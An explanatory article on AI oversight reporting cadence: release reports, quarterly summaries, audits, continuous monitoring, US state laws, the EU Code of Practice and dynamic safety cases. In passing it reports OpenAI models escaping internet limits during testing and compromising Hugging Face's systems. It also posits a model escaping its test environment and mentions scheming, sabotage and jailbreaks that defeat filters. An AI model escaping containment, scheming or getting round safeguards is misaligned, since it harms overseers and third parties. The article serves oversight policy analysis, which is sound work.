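# How often AI developers should report: continuous monitoring and periodic attestation in AI oversight

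## What are the ways to report on an AI system, and how do they differ in timing?

Reporting cadence is how often, and after what events, a company gives information about an AI system it built to an overseer or the public. The overseer might be a government regulator, an independent auditor or the company's own board. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they hold nearly all the evidence about how they build, test and use those models. Developers share some of this evidence on fixed dates or when they launch a product, and some only after an accident. A newer idea is to give independent evaluators near-continuous access to it.

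### One model over a year

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January. It tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and in February lets its own engineers use it to write code and run experiments. A developer's use of its own models in its research and operations is called internal deployment, whether or not it ever releases them. The developer releases the model to the public in April. In June it trains the model a little further and connects it to new tools, but keeps the name. In September a copy running inside the company escapes its test environment and gets into another firm's servers.

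This scenario is realistic. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. The September break-in also has a precedent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and compromised the production systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

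When would an overseer learn of each event? That depends on the kind of report it receives.

| Event | Report at release | Quarterly summary | Incident report | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: safety tests | April | End of March | Never | January |
| February: internal use begins | April, if the developer mentions it | End of March | Never | February |
| April: public release | April | End of June | Never | April |
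| June: more training, new tools | At the next release | End of June, if the developer thinks the change worth including | Never | June |
| September: break-in | At the next release, if at all | End of September | Soon after discovery | September, if the monitoring covers that copy |

In the June row, the developer has launched nothing new and nothing has gone wrong, so neither a release nor an incident prompts a report. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a more serious version of this problem. A developer assesses an internal system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily, adding tools and changing how staff use it. By March the system may have substantially different capabilities, yet the developer has disclosed nothing because it judged each change minor.

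Drift is a change in how a system behaves, or in how people use it, after its last assessment. A material change is one large enough to make that assessment unreliable. Drift can gradually add up to a material change without occurring on any single date.

### Three families of report

Periodic attestation is a signed or published statement, made at intervals or at a release, that a system or a company meets stated conditions. The most demanding form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. One example objective is that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below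 one in ten million per year. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as a release, and a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it before it goes to the decision-maker.

The scope of a safety case determines how long it remains valid. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for one year of expected gains from better prompts and supporting software, plus a margin of additional training. Once the system exceeds that allowance, the developer must prepare a new case. A safety case can therefore set conditions for its own expiry, but someone still has to notice when the system meets them.

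In a model report, which companies often call a system card or model card, the developer describes a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. The developer provides test results but does not necessarily argue that they are good enough.

Audits are also a form of periodic reporting when they happen on a schedule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. For frontier AI, the paper recommends that the auditor be independent of the company and have access to non-public information. It also recommends that the auditor examine the whole organisation, including its internal deployments and safety decisions, whereas a model report usually covers one product.

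Event-triggered reports are due only when something happens. The familiar kind is the incident report, which notifies an authority within a set time that a defined harmful or dangerous event has happened. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers also report near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. They pointed out that the public databases of AI incidents left these out.

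A change, like an accident, can trigger a report. Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer send the regulator an updated safety case within 14 days whenever new facts undermine the old one, such as when an internal model has become more capable or gained wider permissions. They also keep a quarterly report in case many small changes add up to a large one. The weakness of any such trigger is that someone has to decide whether it has been met, and for most changes inside a company, only the company can do that.

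Continuous monitoring gives overseers data or access without fixed gaps, through automated feeds, permanent evaluators or both. A feed might log a model's settings and the behaviour of its public interface, and raise an alert when either departs from what an auditor has approved. The human counterpart is embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators review a developer from the inside with employee-like access. Such a review can also be short, in which case it is not continuous. Brundage and colleagues define continuous monitoring by its purpose, which is to detect changes that might invalidate earlier audit conclusions. On that definition it cannot replace periodic assessment, which supplies the baseline an overseer needs to tell whether a change matters.

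### More than a question of frequency

There is no natural dividing line between these families. If a quarterly report became monthly, then weekly, then hourly, people would at some point start to call it monitoring. Michael Bennett, who argues for continuous supervision of frontier AI companies, therefore treats continuousness as a spectrum with several dimensions.

Reporting methods differ most obviously in how often data arrives, but this difference is also the easiest to overrate. Software can read a real-time feed only if the data are highly standardised, which excludes much of what a supervisor would want to know. Bennett therefore warns against treating real-time data as the most intense form of oversight. A supervisor who meets a manager once a month and asks how the team got comfortable with a decision may hear about a problem that no dashboard has a field for.

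Who initiates a review also matters. Charnock and colleagues distinguish reviews held when the developer chooses, on a fixed schedule, after an event both sides defined beforehand, or unannounced when the evaluator chooses. Two companies could each host four reviews a year and still face very different scrutiny if one picks its own dates and the other never knows when the evaluators will arrive.

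Reports also differ in whether anyone verifies them. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". At the low end, the auditor relies heavily on information the company provides, and at the top, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. They say the upper two levels are not yet feasible. Even an hourly feed would rank low on this scale if nobody verified it.

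No single reporting schedule suits everything, so the serious proposals combine several. According to Bennett, continuous supervision always operates in layers. The bottom layer is light and constant, made up of frequent reports of key figures, data streams that algorithms scan, and routine conversations with staff. The layer above consists of periodic, in-depth examinations of particular topics. Bank supervision already works roughly like this, with large banks filing daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports.

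Brundage and colleagues reach a similar design by asking how fast each thing changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep assessment once or twice a year may be enough. Training runs, releases and incidents call for a review when they occur. Settings and patterns of user behaviour can change at any time, so they want automated monitoring for those.

The main reason not to examine everything continuously is the burden on the people being reviewed. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a trade-off between how current the assurance is and how much work it creates for the organisation, since repeated reviews of the same high-risk areas disrupt the technical and safety teams that work on them. Collecting evidence automatically spares those teams some requests for logs and walkthroughs, but the auditing software then needs oversight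 too.

### From a change to a response

Suppose that on some particular day a model becomes more dangerous than its last assessment allowed for. The time until a regulator responds has four parts:

1. the time until the developer notices the change;
2. the time until the developer reports it;
3. the time until the overseer understands what the report means;
4. the time until the overseer acts.

A reporting interval directly affects only the wait before the report. If reports go out every *d* days, and the developer notices the change at a random moment between two of them, the average wait is *d*/2 and the longest is *d*. Suppose the developer takes 40 days to notice the change, the overseer takes 30 to understand it, and a decision takes another 20. Quarterly reporting adds about 45 days on average, for a total of 135. Weekly reporting cuts the average total to 93.5 days. Daily reporting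 saves only three days more, and no reporting schedule can bring the total below the 90 days that the other three steps take.

The parts are not fully independent. A developer that must report every week may look at its systems more often and so notice changes sooner. An overseer that receives fifty reports a year instead of four may fall behind in reading them. Continuous access, unlike written reports of any frequency, lets the overseer's own staff or software spot a change before the developer does, which eliminates the first two waits.

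Public health agencies already measure outbreak response in a similar way. Under the 2021 7-1-7 target, described in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, health services should detect a suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the authorities within one day of detection, and complete early response actions within seven days of notification. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* reviewed past outbreaks in five countries and found median times of six days for detection, zero for notification and eight for early response, so a rule requiring faster notification would not have saved any time in the typical case.

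The slowest step varies. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports Thai data on 1,435 outbreak events from 2024 and 2025. Notification was the weakest step overall, with 73% of events with usable dates meeting the target, compared with 85% for detection and 83% for response. For dangerous and emerging diseases, detection was the weakest step, with 71% meeting the target, compared with 90% for notification and 99% for response. The comparison with AI is limited because a clinic that reports a case of measles is not reporting on its own product. Still, these differences are a good reason to measure the steps separately before deciding which one to speed up.

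The European Commission's reporting form for AI incidents has separate entries for the dates an incident started, ended and was detected, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). A regulator can therefore work out how long the problem went unnoticed. This is harder with gradual drift, because there may be no start date to enter.

The delay between an overseer learning of a problem and acting on it depends more on legal powers than on information. Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, describes supervision as combining robust powers to gather information with discretion to act on it, for example by delaying a deployment or requiring changes to a system. An overseer with only the information-gathering powers could learn of a dangerous change within the hour and be unable to do anything about it.

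The value of more frequent reporting therefore depends on three questions that can't be answered from the schedule alone. Does a duty to report more often lead a developer to learn more about its own systems, or only to write more about what it already knew? How much opportunity does a given schedule give a developer to conceal what it has found, or to tidy up before a reporting date it can anticipate? And can a regulator detect drift after a release, when the model keeps its name and the developer has reported no change?

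## Which scheduled reports and audits must frontier AI developers produce today?

As of December 2026, frontier developers must make most of their required reports when they release a product. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though SB 315's most distinctive requirement, a yearly outside audit, doesn't start until 2028. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates developers directly, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with it. The US federal government relies on the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026.

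| Rule | What the developer produces | When | Who sees it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Release report | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model | Public | None required |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Public | None required |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | State emergency office, in confidence | None required |
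| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same three documents | As in California, but the state must agree to any other schedule for the summaries | As in California, with a financial regulator in place of the emergency office | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | The same three documents, with the framework due from 2028 | As in California, apparently with state agreement to any other schedule | As in California, with Illinois' own emergency agency | Yearly audit from 2028; redacted report published |
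| EU Code of Practice | Model Report | Before release, after material changes, and at least every six months for top models, with exceptions | EU AI Office; public summary where necessary | AI Office, and usually external evaluators |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety framework | Assessed every 12 months, or sooner if it may be inadequate | EU AI Office; public summary where necessary | AI Office |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Safety team, outside auditor and roadmap for controls | By 31 December 2026 | The roadmap is to be announced | Auditor the company hires |
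| White House Accord (voluntary) | Minimum internal control standards | By 31 January 2027 | No publication date set | Board committee review, which companies "aim" to hold by the same date |
| Anthropic's own practice | Risk report | Every three to six months | Public | Not a statutory duty |

The three state laws share most of their wording, including their definitions. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers carry nearly all the reporting and audit duties. The reports concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition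 covers only listed kinds of incident, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

### California's release report and quarterly summary

SB 53's reporting duties are in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which Public.Law reproduces. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. A smaller developer's report needs little more than basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information counts as a report, so a company that already published detailed system cards could mostly continue its existing practice.

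SB 53 does not define a substantial modification, but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer in the earlier example, which trained its model a little further in June and connected it to new tools, would therefore use its own test to decide whether it owed the public a report. The law also requires the developer to comply with its framework, so it could not ignore the test, but it could have written a lenient one.

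A company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The section does not require the company to publish the new version before acting under it.

Internal deployment does not trigger a public report, because the statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. For internal use, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". The developer can set the alternative schedule by notifying the Office in writing, without needing its agreement. If a company would rather report once a year, the only limit is that the schedule must be "reasonable". The duty also applies to assessments the developer has already made, which raises a separate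 problem about its incentive to make them.

The law does not require anyone outside the company to check these documents. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers may redact the published versions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted text for five years, which at least preserves evidence for a later investigation.

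The legislature had considered a stronger version. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes the bill's backers made to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, moved risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure to confidential summaries, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under the remaining provisions, the analysis says, the Office of Emergency Services would receive summaries and review incident reports. The analysis mentions no power to inspect a company or test a model.

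### New York keeps the text and adds a regulator

New York's legislature first passed a more demanding bill, which as introduced required developers to hire third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law does not require this. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), brought the law close to California's.

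Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer can ask to submit its summaries on a reasonable schedule other than every three months, but a new office inside the Department of Financial Services has to agree. The office can also adopt further reporting and publication requirements by regulation if it decides they would help safety and transparency. New York could use this power to require more frequent reports without passing another law. Developers fund the office in proportionate shares.

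New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership changes or the information in the statement changes materially. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, so the state can use it mainly to identify and contact the developer, not to check safety. A large developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and faces a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

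The attorney general can seek larger fines for wrong or missing safety documents, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers, so the threat of publicity may deter developers more than the fine.

### Illinois pays for a second opinion

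Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It is the only one of the three state laws that requires audits, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant difference among them.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to retain an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit but cannot make the fee depend on the result.

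The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor writes a signed report on whether the developer substantially complied with its duties, where it materially deviated from them and why, and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy. The Agency and the attorney general can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still keep its permitted redactions.

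Such an audit chiefly tests whether the company did what it was required to do and what its own framework promised. An auditor could discover that the developer skipped a test it had committed to run, or failed to send a quarterly summary. But if the framework sets a threshold too high, the developer can comply with it fully, and the auditor has no statutory safety standard by which to judge the threshold. This falls short of the audit of whole-organisation safety that Brundage and colleagues recommended, although the Illinois auditor does look beyond single products to internal controls and internal use.

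The Act requires an annual audit but sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report, and the 30-day period for publication starts only when the report arrives. The duty to publish a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so the first auditor will have little record of compliance with the Illinois law to examine, even though large developers will have been subject to California's version for two years by then.

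Illinois repeats California's three-month default for the internal-use summaries but adds the words "agreed upon by the Agency" (the state's emergency management agency). This most naturally means that the Agency must approve any alternative schedule, as in New York. But the sentence is poorly drafted, and a developer could argue that the phrase applies only to later written updates.

Illinois also requires large developers to let safety staff raise concerns anonymously, and to share these disclosures and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses a director of wrongdoing, the sharing requirement does not apply to that director. The state does not automatically receive these disclosures, but sharing them internally makes it harder for a board to claim later that it was not informed.

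### The EU's six-month rule

Europe has the most detailed rules on when developers must update a report. They are in the Safety and Security Chapter of the Code of Practice, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The chapter's chairs wrote in an accompanying statement on the Future of Life Institute's site that they had drafted it for only about 5 to 15 companies.

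The central document is the Model Report, which a company that has signed the Code gives to the European AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, by the time it places a model on the EU market. In it, the company must justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must also include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can see the model's behavior as well as its scores. Only national security law permits redactions. California's large developers, by comparison, publish summaries.

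After release, a company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the old results. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the company must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before that change reaches the market. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds.

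There is also a backstop. For any model among its most capable on the market, a company must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless one of these exceptions applies:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, a reference model the company has already assessed, for every risk it has identified.

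Suppose a company releases its best model on 1 April, then in June gives it tools that materially change what it can do. The Code requires a new assessment before customers get the tools, whereas California requires a new report only if the company's own framework treats the change as substantial. If the company changes nothing but users gradually find better ways to prompt the model, the Code requires an update once the company has grounds to think its safety argument may no longer hold. Otherwise, the update is due by 1 October if the model's capabilities have changed. A developer that replaces its best model every four or five months may seldom reach this six-month deadline.

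The fixed deadlines also give companies some leeway. A company must share an update within five business days of the update being "confirmed", which means that the company has completed its own approval process. It can submit the initial report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The Code requires companies to monitor their models after release, which should help them notice when an update is due, but the company still makes the first judgement about whether one is.

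Every 12 months, a signatory must assess whether the framework behind its reports is adequate and whether it has followed that framework. It must do so sooner if it has reason to doubt either. The public may see much less than the AI Office does, since signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code normally requires independent external evaluation, and a company that used no external evaluators must justify the omission in its Model Report. The AI Office can then ask for more evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the rules by requesting information, gaining access to models or recalling them. These powers are much stronger than any in the three state laws, but using them requires staff. The chairs recommended expanding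 the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and worried that urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to track developments at the frontier.

The Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers that don't sign must still demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and tell the AI Office which measures they have taken.

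### Washington's deadlines

The United States came close to requiring quarterly federal reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed, under an executive order by President Biden, that developers report to it every quarter on their largest training runs, including safety test results and how they protect model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. The Department had not finalised the proposal when President Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) places the rescission at the start of a year spent dismantling Biden's AI safety measures.

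Trump later partly reversed course. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models for a voluntary 30-day review, down from 90 days in a previous draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

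The Accord had no deadlines until December. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House announced that each company would form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and would aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

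A company can therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditors also arrive a month before the minimum standards are due. In January, an auditor could help identify weak controls, but could not yet test whether the company had followed standards that might not exist. Still, the Accord could bring outside auditors into these companies a year before Illinois requires it, and it covers Nvidia, which is better known for selling chips than for training frontier models.

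### What companies publish on their own schedule

Besides reporting at each release, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The 186-page August 2026 edition disclosed that Anthropic had developed, but not released, a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. This is a good argument for calendar-based public reports, because under SB 53 an unreleased model would have appeared, if anywhere, in a confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services.

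However, a model that enters internal use the day after one report could go unmentioned in this series for half a year. A 186-page report also takes outsiders time to digest, and publishing one every month would be a lot of work.

When a model changes but keeps its name, a release report can use dates to show which version it covers. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI put updated versions of GPT-5.6 into ChatGPT but left the July versions in Codex, its coding product, and in ChatGPT Work. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026), the system card for the new versions, distinguishes them from the old ones by month. Without that label, a user or regulator reading about "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not know which of two models, both in use, the test results described.

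OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describe how the companies test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. Both companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily, before SB 53. California now requires them to review whatever document serves as their statutory framework at least once a year, and to publish a justification when they materially change it. The law does not specify how often they must test a model between releases.

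### How much more should the law require?

The case for staying close to the present rules, at least for now, is that nobody knows enough to write good detailed ones. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A 2024 statute that specified particular tests might well have required companies to keep running them after newer models had made them obsolete. A duty to publish and follow a framework lets companies change their tests while the public can still hold them to what they published.

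Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, start from a similar difficulty. Legislators may entrench bad policy if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues want California to build on the law by strengthening the organisations that evaluate models and ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

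SB 53 as enacted is weak on verification. If the law exists to produce evidence, it matters whether that evidence is true, and a regulator that receives only summaries will struggle to tell. Bailey's point about fast-changing technology is a much better objection to fixed technical standards than to audits. An Illinois auditor checks a company against the company's own current framework, so the audit can keep up with changes in testing without an amendment to the Act. Someone who favours light rules on content can still want independent checks that companies comply with them.

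California's government now proposes to go well beyond audits. In November 2026 the Governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), set out recommendations for the state to write baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. The important change for reporting cadence is that checks would no longer be tied to a model's release. A verifier who follows training would see a dangerous ability appear months before a release report described it, as well as models the company never released.

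These are recommendations, and Governor Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to act on them. Bailey's objection applies more strongly here, because a state agency that writes baseline standards has to keep rewriting them. The agency would also need enough technical staff to know when to order a shutdown.

Two related bills are already law. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. As the Governor's office describes them, these laws organise the supply of auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one. This is a sensible first step because Illinois requires a competent auditor with no financial interest in the client, and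 its mandate cannot work until such firms exist.

Anthropic, one of the regulated companies, also wants more regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and place evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to control.

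The worry is reasonable in general. Resident evaluators and long assessments take up a smaller share of an established company's budget than of a challenger's, and a company that helps write the rules can fit them to its existing practices. How far the worry applies depends on which companies would be covered. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts small companies from Illinois' audit, and a similar threshold could exempt them from Amodei's plan. But it would not help a well-funded newcomer that had crossed the threshold and had no safety department yet, and a power to block training could harm such a company far more than a yearly audit.

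## How soon does a safety report go out of date, and what should trigger the next one?

The claims in a safety report go out of date at different rates, so how long the report stays useful depends on what it covers and how fast those things change. If a developer trains its model for another week, last month's test scores may no longer describe the model, but the report's account of who can halt a release is probably still right.

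### Which changes break which claims

Suppose the developer from the earlier example justified its April release with a safety case that rested on five claims.

| Claim | Evidence in April | Change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot break into a well-defended network | It failed the hardest hacking tests | New training |
| It cannot act on the internet by itself | It has no tools that would let it | New tools |
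| Filters screen every conversation for help with biological weapons | Engineers checked the settings | Altered safeguards |
| Only 50 engineers use the model internally, with narrow permissions | The access list | Wider internal use |
| Users cannot get round the filters | Hired testers tried for two weeks and failed | New attack methods |

In June the developer trained the model further and connected it to new tools, so the developer can no longer rely on its earlier claims about hacking and internet access. The access list is still accurate, but the engineers on it now work with a more capable model, so permissions that were safe in April may be worth reviewing.

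New attack methods can make a safety report out of date even when the developer hasn't changed the model. If someone finds a prompt that makes the model ignore its safeguards (a "jailbreak") and posts it online, a filter that worked the day before can fail. A rule that requires a new report only when the developer modifies the model would not cover this case.

A claim about safeguards can also be false from the start. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report covered the period to 15 July, so the filters must have been off well before the company's previous risk report in February. Anthropic also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in that earlier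 report. Monthly reports might not have helped, since the company could have repeated the same mistaken belief each time. An automatic count of unfiltered conversations could have revealed the problem on the first day.

Real safety arguments are harder to divide into separate parts than the table suggests. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case about sabotage, meaning a model that undermines the people it works for, as a series of numbered claims. One claim covers what to expect before any testing, based on experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates. Another covers what Anthropic found when it tested the model's behaviour before deployment. A new training method could weaken both claims, because earlier models would be a poorer guide and the old tests would not have covered the new model.

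A developer can write down in advance when its safety case will stop holding. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model is unable to scheme (pursue hidden goals while deceiving its overseers). The reviewers recommend two additions to any safety case for a working AI system. Validity boundaries would state the model version, setting and level of capability within which the case holds. Re-evaluation triggers would list the events that require a new review, such as a model update, a jump in test scores or new intelligence about threats. The reviewers also note that without a definition of the system, nobody can tell what the case is about.

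### Safety cases that stay connected to the system

Safety engineers have long worried about stale safety cases. In 2008 Tim Kelly criticised "safety case shelf-ware", documents that organisations write to obtain approval and then leave on a shelf. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that AI researchers borrowed the safety case from safety engineering but left out the work that continues throughout a system's life. Critics of AI safety cases have therefore often criticised a weaker version than the one safety engineers recommend.

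Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a remedy for frontier AI in 2024, which they called dynamic safety cases. The developer connects claims to things it measures, so that a change in the measurements shows which claims need review. For the jailbreak claim in the table, this could work as follows:

1. The developer rewrites the claim so that it can fail a test: "fewer than 1% of known jailbreaks get past the filters."
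2. It chooses an indicator, here the share of a regularly updated collection of jailbreaks that succeed each week.
3. It fixes the limit at 1% before seeing any results.
4. When the weekly figure reaches 3%, software flags the claim, along with every broader claim that depends on it.
5. A person decides whether to repair the filters, restrict the model or rewrite the case.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) develops the method further with a template for systems that keep changing through retraining, fresh data, new supporting software and new tools. Under this template, a developer can cite its controls to show that it can undo a bad update, compare a new version with the old one to show that the new one is no less safe, and use running statistics with alert thresholds to support claims about performance in the field. Every piece of evidence carries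 a timestamp and a link to earlier versions, so a reviewer can see which version of the system it describes.

A developer that compares each version only with the one before it can miss a gradual decline in safety. Suppose it accepts any update that makes the filters no more than 2% less effective than the previous version. After 20 such updates, the filters could have lost about a third of their effectiveness (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), even though every update passed. The developer also needs to compare each version with the last one it assessed in full.

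Indicators work well for filters because failures are easy to count. They are much less useful for a claim such as "the model has no hidden goals", which nobody knows how to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. If a model already passes nearly every task in a test, the developer cannot use that test to detect further improvement, and an indicator built on it will fail to trigger a new report when one is most needed.

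Company policies are vaguer than these proposals. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind says it may update its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends the company for planning to monitor after release but asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary. Without that detail, if a year passes with no update, outsiders cannot tell whether nothing important changed or the company just did not consider an update necessary.

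### Release dates against calendar dates

Most developers already test a model and publish a model report at launch, so lawmakers find it convenient to attach new duties to the launch. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that tying duties to the launch is a mistake.

His most practical objection is that launches are already rushed and complicated. Anything that can block a launch has to be finished by launch day, even if its quality suffers. Safety researchers then hurry to produce a document when they could have done better or more useful work with another month.

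Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal deployment. By launch, the company's staff have usually been using the model for a while, and a thief could already have stolen it, so a report at launch comes too late for those risks. It may also lead people inside and outside the company to believe that a model is harmless until customers get it, which he considers a damaging misconception.

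A duty to report at launch also does not cover a model that never launches. This matters most when a company's internal models are far ahead of its products, either because the company has become more secretive or because AI is speeding up its research. The duty may even give a company another reason to keep its best model to itself, since releasing the model would bring scrutiny and using it internally would not.

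Greenblatt prefers roughly quarterly reports. His second choice is a report within some fixed period after each release, such as a month. He would also require companies to cover an unreleased model in the next quarterly report if it is clearly more capable than anything they sell and staff have used it for longer than a set time. He would let companies delay publication by a few months to avoid revealing their launch plans, as long as progress is not too fast.

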